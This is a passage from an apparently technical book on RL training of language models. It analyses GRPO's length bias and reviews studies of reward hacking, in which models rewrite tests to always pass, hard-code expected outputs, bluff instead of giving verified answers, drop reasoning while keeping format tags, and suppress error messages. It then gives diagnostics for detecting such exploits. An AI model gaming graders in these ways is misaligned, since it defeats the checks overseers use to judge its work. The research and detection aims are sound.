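Responses can also grow longer because of the training loss. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and its standard form then averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that this introduces a bias. Leaving out clipping, the update from one group is

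(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / |oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇log π(oᵢ,ₜ)

where G is the number of rollouts, Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, |oᵢ| is its length and oᵢ,ₜ is its token at position t. Each token therefore has a weight of Aᵢ / |oᵢ|. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, that weight is −0.002 per token if the answer has 500 tokens and −0.0005 if it has 2,000. The longer answer receives a quarter of the penalty per token.

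The true gradient of expected reward does not divide by length. It multiplies the advantage by the sum of the token terms, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response. Dividing by length therefore weakens the correction to a 2,000-token answer four times as much as the correction to a 500-token one. The longer answer's extra tokens don't make up for this, because the true gradient already counts them. Long wrong answers lose probability too slowly compared with short ones, so the policy's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, dividing by length favors short ones, because it weakens their boost less.

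Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, which divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because doing so gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method. Response length rose with reward in both runs. When reward growth slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, but the two methods performed about equally well on benchmarks, so the extra length under GRPO did little or nothing for accuracy. Researchers have often interpreted growing length as a sign that a model is learning to reason more deeply. This comparison is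 evidence against that interpretation once reward growth has slowed.

Five open-source PPO implementations that the researchers examined also divide by length, although PPO's published objective doesn't. Rising length in a PPO run may therefore have the same cause.

### How much the bias lengthens responses

Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, call it the main cause of longer responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. Under GRPO, correct responses lengthened slightly, while wrong ones first shortened and then lengthened substantially. When they trained only on correct responses, the model's correct and wrong responses stayed similar in length. This fits the claim that the weak penalty on long wrong responses causes the growth.

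Wang, Xu and colleagues found a much smaller change. On 100 school maths problems, the average length of wrong answers rose 5%, from 281 tokens at step 100 to 295 late in GRPO training, while correct answers stayed at 212. The paper calls this a "length explosion", but given the accuracy of its GRPO models, the average probably covers only ten to twenty wrong answers, so the difference could be chance.

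Selection could also raise the average length of wrong answers, even if the policy writes no more than before on any given problem. As a policy improves, the problems it still fails are increasingly the hard ones, which tend to need longer responses. This is a particular concern for the Countdown comparison, because the model trained only on correct responses solved 54% of test puzzles and the GRPO model solved 71%. It is less of a concern for the comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, because their accuracy was similar.

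### Why responses can shorten as accuracy rises

In other runs, responses get shorter as the policy improves. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute this partly to the same division by length. They argue that responses shorten when most rollouts are correct, because the preference for short correct answers then outweighs the preference for long wrong ones, and lengthen when most rollouts are wrong.

They add that positive and negative contributions roughly balance in each GRPO step, so the bias does not have a very significant effect. The advantages in every group sum to zero whatever the pass rate, which supports this point. Higher accuracy therefore does not by itself push GRPO towards shorter responses.

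Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which clips whole responses instead of individual tokens, can upset this balance. With the usual settings, clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and little offsets their bias towards brevity. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with each method under otherwise identical conditions, responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

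Their correction multiplies each response's loss by its length. In a 7-billion-parameter text model, responses averaged 3,940 tokens with the correction and 2,611 without it, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was 14.7% with it and 11.8% without it. The bias can therefore reduce accuracy as well as length, presumably because shorter responses leave less room for reasoning.

The training problems also affect response length through the reward. When the researchers added a harder maths dataset, the vision-language model's responses grew longer even under GSPO, so the same loss can produce either trend. The researchers attribute the increase to the more complex reasoning that the new problems required.

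Responses can get shorter without affecting the score. In Wu's experiments, the text after the boxed answer kept shrinking long after scores had levelled off. Most of this extra text came from a few extremely long responses, and responses that contained code tended to be longer. Wu's loss averaged over all the tokens in a batch and did not divide by each response's length, so GRPO's length bias can't explain the shortening.

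### Reward models that favour long answers

A learned reward model can reward length directly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) documented this in an earlier generation of systems in *A Long Way to Go*, where they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks. Training raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (general questions with human preferences between answers), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes), and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

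To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted responses by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. They calculated how much the average reward in each bucket changed during training, then averaged these changes, weighting each by the number of responses in its bucket. The result estimates how much reward would have risen if the mix of lengths had stayed the same.

In a hypothetical example, 80% of responses before training are short and score 0.20 on average, while 20% are long and score 1.00, so mean reward is 0.36. After training, 20% are short and score 0.25 on average, while 80% are long and score 1.05, so mean reward is 0.89. Mean reward has risen by 0.53, but the average within each length group has risen by only 0.05. The shift towards long responses accounts for about 91% of the gain.

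| Task | Total reward gain | Gain within buckets | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues attribute 70% to 90% of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD to length. Their figures for standard training imply 98% for WebGPT and 73% for RLCD. The 98% figure is less reliable because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept WebGPT responses shorter, length accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT and 81% on RLCD. Length mattered less on Stack, probably because responses to its questions were already close to the token limit.

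The method can't show why longer answers score higher. A policy that learns to include more relevant facts will usually write longer answers, and the method will attribute the improvement to length. It can also miss padding that doesn't make answers unusually long, such as the irrelevant features in the access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues.

### Whether a gain from length is an exploit

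A longer answer may simply be better, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length can reflect how informative an answer is. They tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models simulating human annotators then compared the trained models with the starting model. The table shows how often these simulated annotators chose each alternative over the starting model.

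| Alternative | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer responses on average than training the model for length, but those responses did worse. Training for length must therefore have improved something besides length, perhaps the amount of descriptive detail. Length-only training did worse without the KL penalty on all three tasks, probably because the penalty discourages repetitive filler. These results support treating at least part of a length gain as benign.

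These results also point to a weakness in the reward models, which were trained on human preferences but guided the policy no better than a formula that counts tokens. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT preference data so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned little about answer quality apart from length.

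The clearest sign of exploitation comes from a WebGPT run with rewards rescaled during training. Its responses averaged 128 tokens and a reward of −0.05, compared with 230 tokens and 0.25 under standard training. Annotators still preferred them to the standard responses in 49% of comparisons. Standard training therefore produced longer responses and 0.30 more reward without a detectable improvement. If the annotators favoured longer answers, as the researchers suspected, the 49% would understate the quality of the shorter responses.

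On RLCD, the same change reduced average length only from 94 to 82 tokens, but the annotators preferred the shorter responses in just 41% of comparisons. The additional reward there may have reflected a real improvement, or the annotators may have shared the reward model's bias toward length. We can't tell which from the annotators' preferences alone.

A reward gain from longer responses is an exploit when the added text is repetition that the grader rewards. Extra facts that answer the question are part of the task, even if they raise the score by making the answer longer. A single response can contain both kinds of added text.

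### A policy that stopped reasoning

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) encountered the opposite problem in a run described in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They gave Qwen3-8B a research goal and two ideas, and asked it to reason about which idea would score better on a benchmark before choosing. They took the correct choices from published benchmark results and trained the model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by each response's length.

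A correct choice earned 3 points and anything else lost 3. The tag that marks reasoning and the label before the answer each earned half a point if present and lost half a point if missing. A correct response with both therefore scored 4, and a wrong one with both scored −2.

Towards step 24,000, response length rose sharply and reward fell sharply. Many responses may have reached the 3,600-token limit before giving an answer. The average length then fell to 9 tokens and stayed there, while reward recovered to about its level before step 23,000. The policy now produced only the required formatting and the answer, with no reasoning.

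Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking. The format points were meant to encourage reasoning that a reader could inspect, but the policy earned them without doing any reasoning. When they added a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, the policy met the length requirement by repeating three or four sentences before answering.

An opponent could reply that the policy was still doing the main task, because even without writing out its reasoning, it had to pick the idea with the better published result to earn the 3 points for a correct choice. If the goal is an accurate forecast, a correct nine-token answer achieves it with far less compute.

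Accuracy on held-out pairs supports this reply. The researchers counted a forecast as correct only if the model chose the better idea with the pair in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. A model fine-tuned to output only its choice scored 77.1%. The model trained directly with DAPO scored 72.7%, although it is unclear whether that was the nine-token version or the later one with a minimum length. A third model, trained first on examples of reasoning and then with DAPO, produced coherent reasoning and scored 71.4%. Visible reasoning was evidently not needed for accurate forecasts on this task.

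The researchers can also answer the opponent by pointing to the third model, which reasoned coherently with little difference in accuracy. Reasoning was therefore possible on this task, even though the policy in the nine-token run dropped it. The reward did not check for reasoning between the tags. A user who asked that policy for a justified forecast would receive only the forecast.

Each side is right about a different part of the reward. The points for correct choices reflect real forecasting, while the half point for the reasoning tag is an exploit when no reasoning follows it. That half point is too small to explain the recovery from the crash, and the policy could already earn it before the crash by reasoning as intended. The policy did exploit a format rule, but reward only returned to its earlier level, so the run isn't evidence that the exploit produced a late gain.

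## Whether exploits appear after mastery or where the task is still too hard

According to the headroom argument, exploitation takes over once honest gains run out, so exploits should become common late in training, when the policy has mastered most of its tasks. On the rival view, exploits should spread wherever honest success is rare, whether early or late in training, because an exploit there earns far more reward than an honest attempt.

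### What an exploit gains on easy and hard prompts

Suppose a pass/fail grader always accepts a certain exploit. On a prompt that the policy solves honestly with probability p, switching to the exploit raises expected reward by 1 − p. The gain is 0.05 on a prompt the policy solves 95% of the time and 0.90 on one it solves 10% of the time.

GRPO's updates reflect this difference. The values in the table are for a group of eight rollouts, with one exploit and seven honest attempts, averaged over the possible results of the honest attempts.

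| Honest success rate | Gain from the exploit | Groups where only the exploit passes | Average advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | almost none | +0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.8% | +0.93 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 48% | +2.09 |

The exploit gets about 17 times as much reinforcement on the hardest prompt as on the easiest. On the easiest prompt, all eight rollouts pass in 70% of the groups that contain the exploit, which leaves it with zero advantage. The contrast is sharper if the grader accepts the exploit only 80% of the time. Its average advantage is then −0.15 on the easiest prompt and 0.70 on the hardest.

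On any prompt, 1 − p is the most that either an exploit or honest improvement could add, so both possible gains shrink equally as the policy masters the prompt. This is a problem for the headroom argument. The argument works better for prompts that the policy can't learn to solve, where only an exploit can raise the reward.

A run's averages can make the two predictions hard to tell apart. Suppose the policy solves 80% of its training prompts 98% of the time and the other 20% only 10% of the time. Its mean success rate is about 80%, and if it plateaus there, an engineer might say it has mastered the task. But the hard prompts account for 18 of the 19.6 percentage points between that mean and a perfect score. If exploits then spread on those prompts, they would appear both after the plateau, as the exploitation view predicts, and on the hardest problems, as the rival view predicts.

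Models that have finished training tend to cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games with built-in loopholes, at five levels of difficulty. In *Wordle*, for example, harder games allowed fewer guesses. The hacking rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. But each combination had only ten games, and the result doesn't show when in training the models learned to hack.

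### A direct test of the pay-offs

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) varied the rewards during training. In its main task, a model with 3 billion parameters decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the model can say so and list everything that does, which earns a reward of r if a checker confirms the list. It can also bluff by claiming that the conclusion follows, which always earns b, without any check.

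If honest attempts succeed with probability p, they earn pr on average. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that honest attempts would persist when pr/b is above 1, with p measured before training. They tested this in seven conditions, including two coding models and a maths task where the easy alternative was to answer "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as at most 20% honest answers.

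Honesty also survived in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1. At a ratio of 0.95, it fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Training had raised the success rate of honest attempts from 0.77 to about 0.87, so they earned more reward than bluffs before bluffs had replaced them. A control rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that improving did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the runs with a real checker and collapsed in all nine with random rewards.

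Raising the success rate beforehand also helped. On a harder version of the task, the model started with a success rate of p = 0.66, and three runs at one reward ratio ended 20% to 47% honest. Preliminary training that rewarded only verified answers raised the same model's p to 0.77, and three runs from there at the same reward ratio ended 78% to 82% honest. The higher success rate may not be the whole explanation, because the preliminary training had also settled the model's verdicts on problems where the conclusion does follow.

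These results favour the rival prediction, that exploits appear while the task is still too hard. Bluffs spread in the first few dozen steps, when honest attempts still failed often, and greater skill made the policy less prone to bluffing. Some runs above the threshold still moved towards bluffing at first, because updates on the other problems reinforced the same verdict.

However, the design limits this result. With p at 0.77, a ratio of 0.95 means that a verified honest answer earned about 1.23 times as much reward as a bluff. An ordinary pass/fail grader rewards both equally, so the ratio is p and can't exceed 1. Honest work can then at best tie with an exploit that always succeeds, however skilled the policy becomes. Mastering a prompt therefore weakens the pressure towards the exploit but doesn't reverse it.

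### When exploits take over a coding run

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when exploits take over. It trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems, in 325 runs covering 33 recipes, or combinations of starting model, problem order, learning rate, number of rollouts per prompt and similar settings. In most runs, the model was told that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its program but wasn't shown that function. The model could therefore write its own version, and passing it earned the same reward as passing the real tests.

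They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. Their count includes failed attempts at rigging and working programs that come with a rigged test function. This is broader than the definition of an exploit used so far, so onset can occur without any rise in reward.

The onset of hacking varied considerably between runs that differed only in random seed. The researchers ran each of eight recipes ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two sets of five. The median onsets of the two sets differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the recipe that left the most hack-prone problems until last. A single run is therefore weak evidence of when a recipe leads to hacking.

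The hacking rate before training didn't reliably predict onset either. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more at the start took substantially longer to reach onset. Part of the reason is that training can reinforce only behavior that appears in the sampled rollouts. A hack with a 0.1% probability per rollout appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts and 6.2% of groups of 64. Onset did tend to come earlier with more rollouts per prompt.

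A hack's initial rate also does not predict how far it will spread to other problems. In a second set of runs, the prompt asked for the shortest possible code and showed a few example tests, which the policy could pass without solving the problem. Many early programs were wrong but happened to pass the examples. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer at first, but they came to dominate.

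Deng and colleagues built a simulator to capture these effects. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else, and it uses past runs to estimate how a result on one problem changes those probabilities on the others. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of using five real runs to predict five others.

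They then used the simulator to choose among orderings of the same problems, and checked the choices with real training. On average, hacking onset came 96.6% later with four selected orderings than with four standard ones. Before onset, the rate of correct programs without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Reordering can therefore roughly double the time before hacking dominates, without removing the loophole or the hard problems.

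One of the standard orders started with the easiest problems, and hacking began earlier under it than under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in the run, when correct programs are rare and compete little with hacks. Hacking in such a run would appear late because the hard problems came late, and an engineer could easily mistake it for a consequence of mastery.

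The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and part of the effect may come from measuring onset on the rollouts in the current batch. If hacks are more common on hard problems, a batch of hard problems will contain more hacks even if the policy hasn't changed. Scoring a fixed set of problems throughout the run would remove the influence of batch difficulty.

The mix of problems matters as well as their order. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

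### Exploits that displace correct answers

Exploits can also spread to problems that the policy could learn to solve, so the rival prediction doesn't explain every case. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown arithmetic puzzle into a programming task with two files, one for the solution and one for the test. The policy can write to both, so besides finding a valid expression, it can change the target number to one that it can reach or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Training used only the test result, while the researchers separately checked each expression against the original puzzle.

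Only two of the eight models learned to exploit the test when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzle, although the same loophole was available to them throughout.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that were exploits. (o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, which fits the rival prediction.) Those few exploits were enough for most of the larger models that had previously ignored the loophole to learn to use it almost every time, though Llama-3.1-8B still didn't.

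Some models began using exploits after their rate of correct solutions had levelled off, as the exploitation view predicts. Others switched to exploits when they were already producing correct solutions.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with exploits in 96.3% of its responses, so at most 3.7% were correct. When the researchers removed the exploits from the fine-tuning examples and repeated the training, the same model reached about 78% correct. Exploits had therefore replaced correct answers on most of the problems it could have learned to solve.

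This is consistent with the pay-off comparison, because a model that can solve 78% of its problems still gains 22 points by exploiting all of them. Rewriting the test works equally well on every puzzle, so once the policy has learned to do it on problems it fails, it can make the same edit on the rest without losing reward.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried cutting the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25. Honest attempts then earn more reward on average on any problem that the policy solves more than 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, respectively. All three cuts brought the exploit rate below 20%, and larger cuts worked better. The rate of correct solutions recovered and kept rising.

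### Runs in which exploits stayed rare

A known loophole doesn't guarantee that exploits will supply much of the reward. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a flawed verifier, plus a secure verifier for comparison. The difference between the two verifiers' rewards measures how much reward comes from responses that only the flawed one accepts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that this difference grew about five times more slowly than reward in one training run.

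By that figure, exploits could account for at most about a fifth of the rise in reward. The true share was smaller, because many of the responses in the gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier's tests missed. The team tried many variations, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and found that the models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

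The choice of model may explain part of this. The team later fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 in fewer than 5%. Comparing rewards alone can't predict this difference in how readily the models used loopholes they were about equally able to find.

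Exploits also stayed rare in a far larger project. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, mostly on programming tasks, for two models, the larger of which has about a trillion parameters. In early experiments, the models sometimes looked up published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair, for example by installing a newer release of the software and reading its source code. In the final run, the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout for both models.

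Before training, Xiaomi's engineers tried to limit reward hacking by removing leaked solutions from the environments, restricting network access and using an agent to search for remaining loopholes. They repeated the cleaning until the agent found none. During training, they audited rollouts regularly, and a grading agent set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero.

That last step determines whether training reinforces the exploit. Xiaomi computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward. In a group of 16 rollouts with eight correct answers, seven failures and one exploit, an exploit that counts as a pass has an advantage of +0.44, so the update makes it more likely. When the grader resets its reward to zero, the advantage falls to −0.50 and the update makes the exploit less likely.

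A low share under these conditions could therefore occur whether the pressure to exploit an unfiltered grader is strong or weak. Confirmed hacks can't explain any of the reward gain, because they earned no reward. The 2% figure excludes hacks that the grading agent missed, which could still have earned reward.

A smaller comparison suggests that the filtering mattered. Xiaomi trained its smaller model on programming tasks with and without the grading agent, which also compares the quality of passing solutions. Without the agent, the policies increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation checks and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. These are ways to pass more tests without doing the task better, though not all of them are exploits.

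The main run also doesn't test the claim about late gains, because both models were still getting better at the task. During training, scores on a separate programming benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 for the larger model and from 48.7 to 65.7 for the smaller one.

### The argument that hard tasks teach cheating

The forum post *We need to RL less* blames recent models' reward hacking on developers who train them on tasks at the edge of their ability, where they fail most of the time. It argues that this much pressure leaves a model no room to consider anything besides its score. It proposes training on tasks that a model passes about once in four attempts.

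The post draws on *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The essay cites Anthropic research that found an internal pattern resembling desperation becomes active when a model works for a long time on a task that seems impossible, and that this pattern is linked to behaviour like reward hacking. 1a3orn infers that the pattern is active during much of reinforcement learning and that every eventual success reinforces it.

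In the essay, 1a3orn also considers the objection that if developers fix their graders so that exploits never earn reward, training shouldn't reinforce them, however hard the tasks are. 1a3orn replies with an experiment in which researchers collected a model's answers under instructions that permitted cheating on tests, removed every answer that cheated, and trained a model on the rest without those instructions. The trained model still cheated far more often than before. This shows that training can pass on a tendency to cheat even when every cheating answer has been filtered out, but the remaining answers were still written with permission to cheat. The idea that honest successes on very hard tasks carry the same tendency is still a guess, and 1a3orn calls the whole account speculative.

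One reader objected that the supposed desperation is hard to distinguish from looking for unconventional solutions, which an intelligent system should do when ordinary methods fail. On this view, the problem is what the model is willing to try. Another doubted that anyone would give up the capabilities gained from training on hard tasks. A third asked whether any study had compared training on tasks with success rates of about 25% and 1.5%, and the post's author didn't point to one.

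The reward comparison gives a partial answer. When the honest success rate rises from 1.5% to 25%, the gain from a perfect exploit falls only from 0.985 to 0.75. But in a group with one exploit and seven honest attempts, the chance that every honest attempt fails drops from 90% to 13%. The exploit still earns more reward on average, but the group usually includes honest successes, which the update also reinforces.

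The post also advises developers to give up the last few per cent of improvement. That would make sense if exploits came mainly from late training. It doesn't follow from the argument about hard tasks, because a developer who stopped early could still have spent the whole run on problems that the model almost never solved.

### Rewards without a ceiling and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from graders with a maximum score. With an uncapped reward model, the gain from an exploit need not shrink as the policy improves. If padding an answer adds 0.3 to its score whether or not the answer is correct, it adds as much on a prompt solved 95% of the time as on one solved 10% of the time. The exploitation view is therefore better supported for uncapped rewards, as the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest, and the results from capped graders aren't evidence against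 it in that setting.

The evidence is also limited in scale, because apart from Xiaomi's filtered run, the training experiments above mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. A stronger model solves more of its tasks legitimately, which reduces the gain from exploiting them, but it may also find loopholes that a smaller model would never sample. Developers also tend to give stronger models harder tasks, which restores the gain from exploits. These experiments can't show which effect is larger in an unfiltered training run of a frontier model.

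They also don't directly test the two predictions against each other. That would require grouping training prompts by honest success rate and tracking the exploit rate in each group before and after held-out accuracy levels off. The honest success rate would have to be measured in a comparable run with the loophole closed, because exploits lower the measured rate wherever they replace correct answers.

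## How to tell the sources of a late gain apart in training logs

Training logs don't normally record which accepted rollouts are exploits, but an engineer can narrow down the source of a late gain by combining several tests. Some tests use numbers the run has already produced, so it makes sense to run these before the ones that need extra computation or people's time.

### Held-out accuracy

An engineer who has found a residual gain will already have measured held-out accuracy. If it falls while reward holds or rises, the model may be exploiting the grader. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly matching answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Flat held-out accuracy is harder to interpret because it could result from either greater consistency on practised problems or exploits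 that replace failed attempts.

The plateau may also be an artefact of a small evaluation set. One checkpoint of Verma's agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a set of 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. Even with 1,000 questions, a two-point improvement could go undetected, and an improvement of that size might explain much of a small late gain.

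Verma estimates that training reward trailed real capability by 50 to 100 steps in the book's runs. A lag like that can keep reward rising after held-out accuracy levels off, without any separate cause. Verma recommends measuring the lag in each setup by shifting one curve against the other until the two correlate best.

Testing a model on new prompts does not reveal grader exploitation if the training grader also scores the new answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter judge until its answers became vacuous. On 5,000 separate problems, the judge still rated about 90% of those answers correct.

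### The co-saturation test

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, formalize the comparison between training reward and held-out reward as a four-step test. They expect the two to approach their plateaus at the same relative pace, or "co-saturate", when a policy is improving at the task.

1. Fit a saturating curve to each series to estimate its starting value R₀ and its plateau R∞.
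2. Convert each series into a progress score, u = (R − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀), which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the plateau.
3. Plot held-out progress against training progress. A run that co-saturates follows the diagonal, and a run whose held-out reward lags falls below it.
4. Compare the speeds. If the distance to the plateau shrinks exponentially, −log(R∞ − R) rises in a straight line, and its slope λ is the speed of approach. The coupling ratio is ρ = λ_held-out / |λ_training|, which they estimate over a moving window covering 45% of the evaluated steps.

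Suppose training reward rises from 0.70 to 0.80 over 100 steps, with a plateau of 0.90. The distance to the plateau halves, so λ is 0.0069 per step. If held-out reward rises from 0.65 to 0.67 over the same steps, with a plateau of 0.75, its distance shrinks by a fifth and λ is 0.0022. The coupling ratio, held-out λ divided by training λ, is about 0.32. Ghosh and colleagues regard a ratio near 1 as healthy and a ratio falling towards 0 as the signature of reward hacking.

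They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, using groups of 4 and 16 rollouts. With groups of 4, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat fell well below the diagonal, and their coupling ratios stayed below 1 throughout training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with groups of 16 had the healthiest run, with a ratio of about 1 for the middle 80% of training. Larger groups generally moved runs closer to the diagonal.

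The test doesn't separate hacking from overfitting. Ghosh and colleagues count a run as hacking whenever training reward keeps approaching its plateau and the held-out objective fails to follow, but overfitting produces the same lag. Chen and colleagues saw it in a maths run with an answer key and described it as overfitting, and Ye and colleagues call a similar gap implicit reward overfitting. The GSM8K reward also compared a final answer with a key, which leaves little to exploit, so overfitting is at least as plausible an explanation for the two flagged models. The effect of group size supports this explanation, because Ghosh and colleagues attribute the better coupling in larger groups to less noisy gradients, which don't make a grader harder to fool.

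The ratio is also least reliable where a residual gain occurs, because λ_training approaches zero as training reward nears its plateau. The ratio can then jump to extreme values, which the researchers dismiss as numerical artefacts. They evaluated only every 100 steps, and with groups of 4 the fitted curves explained 55% to 69% of the variation in most held-out series. The plateau estimates behind the two hacking verdicts are therefore uncertain.

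Some grader exploitation would pass the test. Converting each series to a 0-to-1 scale removes the size of its gain, so a run that gains 20 points in training and 2 on held-out problems can still follow the diagonal. An exploit that works equally well on held-out problems scored by the same grader also gives a coupling ratio near 1. The test helps find when the two curves separate, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

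### Truncation and parse failures

To see how much of a gain could come from finishing on time and better formatting, an engineer can track the share of rollouts that reach the token limit and the share in which the checker finds no answer. A rollout cut off before answering falls into both groups, so the engineer should count it once. If the combined share falls from 4% to 1%, these improvements can add at most 3 points of reward.

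The actual contribution depends on what share of the recovered answers is correct. An engineer can estimate this from an earlier checkpoint by continuing its cut-off rollouts under a higher length limit and rereading the unreadable ones with a more tolerant parser. The share could be low. Verma warns of runs in which the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, because the model has learned only the format.

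Some parsers take the last number in a response when they find no marked answer. The missing answer then appears in the log as a wrong one, or occasionally as a right one, and the counters miss the failure.

Evaluations need the same counters. In one of Verma's evaluations, a 512-token limit and a loose parser made a trained model look broken. With a 2,048-token limit and a parser that accepted only boxed answers, the model scored 90.5% and its base model scored 89.5%.

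### Success counts for each prompt

Mean reward averages over prompts that the policy nearly always solves and prompts that it nearly always fails. Logging the number of passes among each prompt's eight rollouts separates the two groups. Greater consistency moves prompts from five, six or seven passes to eight, which was the main pattern in the overtraining run by Chen and colleagues. If a tenth of prompts go from six passes to eight, mean reward rises by 2.5 percentage points.

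A jump from zero passes to seven or eight needs a different explanation. The policy may have found an exploit, acquired a new skill or memorized the answer. A long period of failure doesn't show that later success is illegitimate. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a study of how models learn new algorithms through reinforcement learning, reports a coding run in which fewer than 1% of programs passed all their tests for about 450 steps, which the paper calls a period of exploration. Only reading the rollouts can show whether the policy later passed by solving the problem.

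A model can also fail every rollout on a prompt that it sometimes solves. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives p^G + (1 − p)^G as the chance that all G rollouts for a prompt get the same result, where p is the true success rate. With eight rollouts per group and a 5% success rate, every rollout fails in 66% of groups. A prompt may therefore go from zero passes to one or two without any change in the model's true success rate.

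Changes in the middle of the range are noisy too. If the true success rate stays at 75%, two separate groups of eight attempts differ by at least one pass 77% of the time. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through GRPO training. The mean success rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%, but 53% of problems reversed direction at least once, counting changes of at least 12.5 percentage points. With a threshold of 25 points, only 5% did. Some of the smaller reversals may reflect real forgetting, and others sampling noise.

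One way to reduce the noise is to sample many more rollouts for each prompt in a fixed set at a few checkpoints. For a prompt with a 90% success rate, the standard error falls from 10.6 points with eight rollouts to 3.8 with 64. Choosing the prompts in advance matters because prompts picked for having zero passes in one batch will tend to do better in the next by chance.

Success counts can't reveal exploits that replace correct answers. If the policy switches from solving a problem to rewriting the problem's test, the log records eight passes for that prompt both before and after the switch.

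### Reward within length buckets

Comparing rewards among responses of similar length shows how much of a gain came with a change in length, as in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. For a late gain, the engineer would compare the checkpoint where held-out performance levelled off with a later one on the same prompts.

If a learned reward model's scores barely rise within each length bucket, length or something that changes with it probably explains the gain, though the longer answers could still be better. Verma suggests also tracking the number of tokens per correct answer, which rises when responses grow and accuracy doesn't. The extra tokens are then wasted, but the cause may be the training loss instead of the reward.

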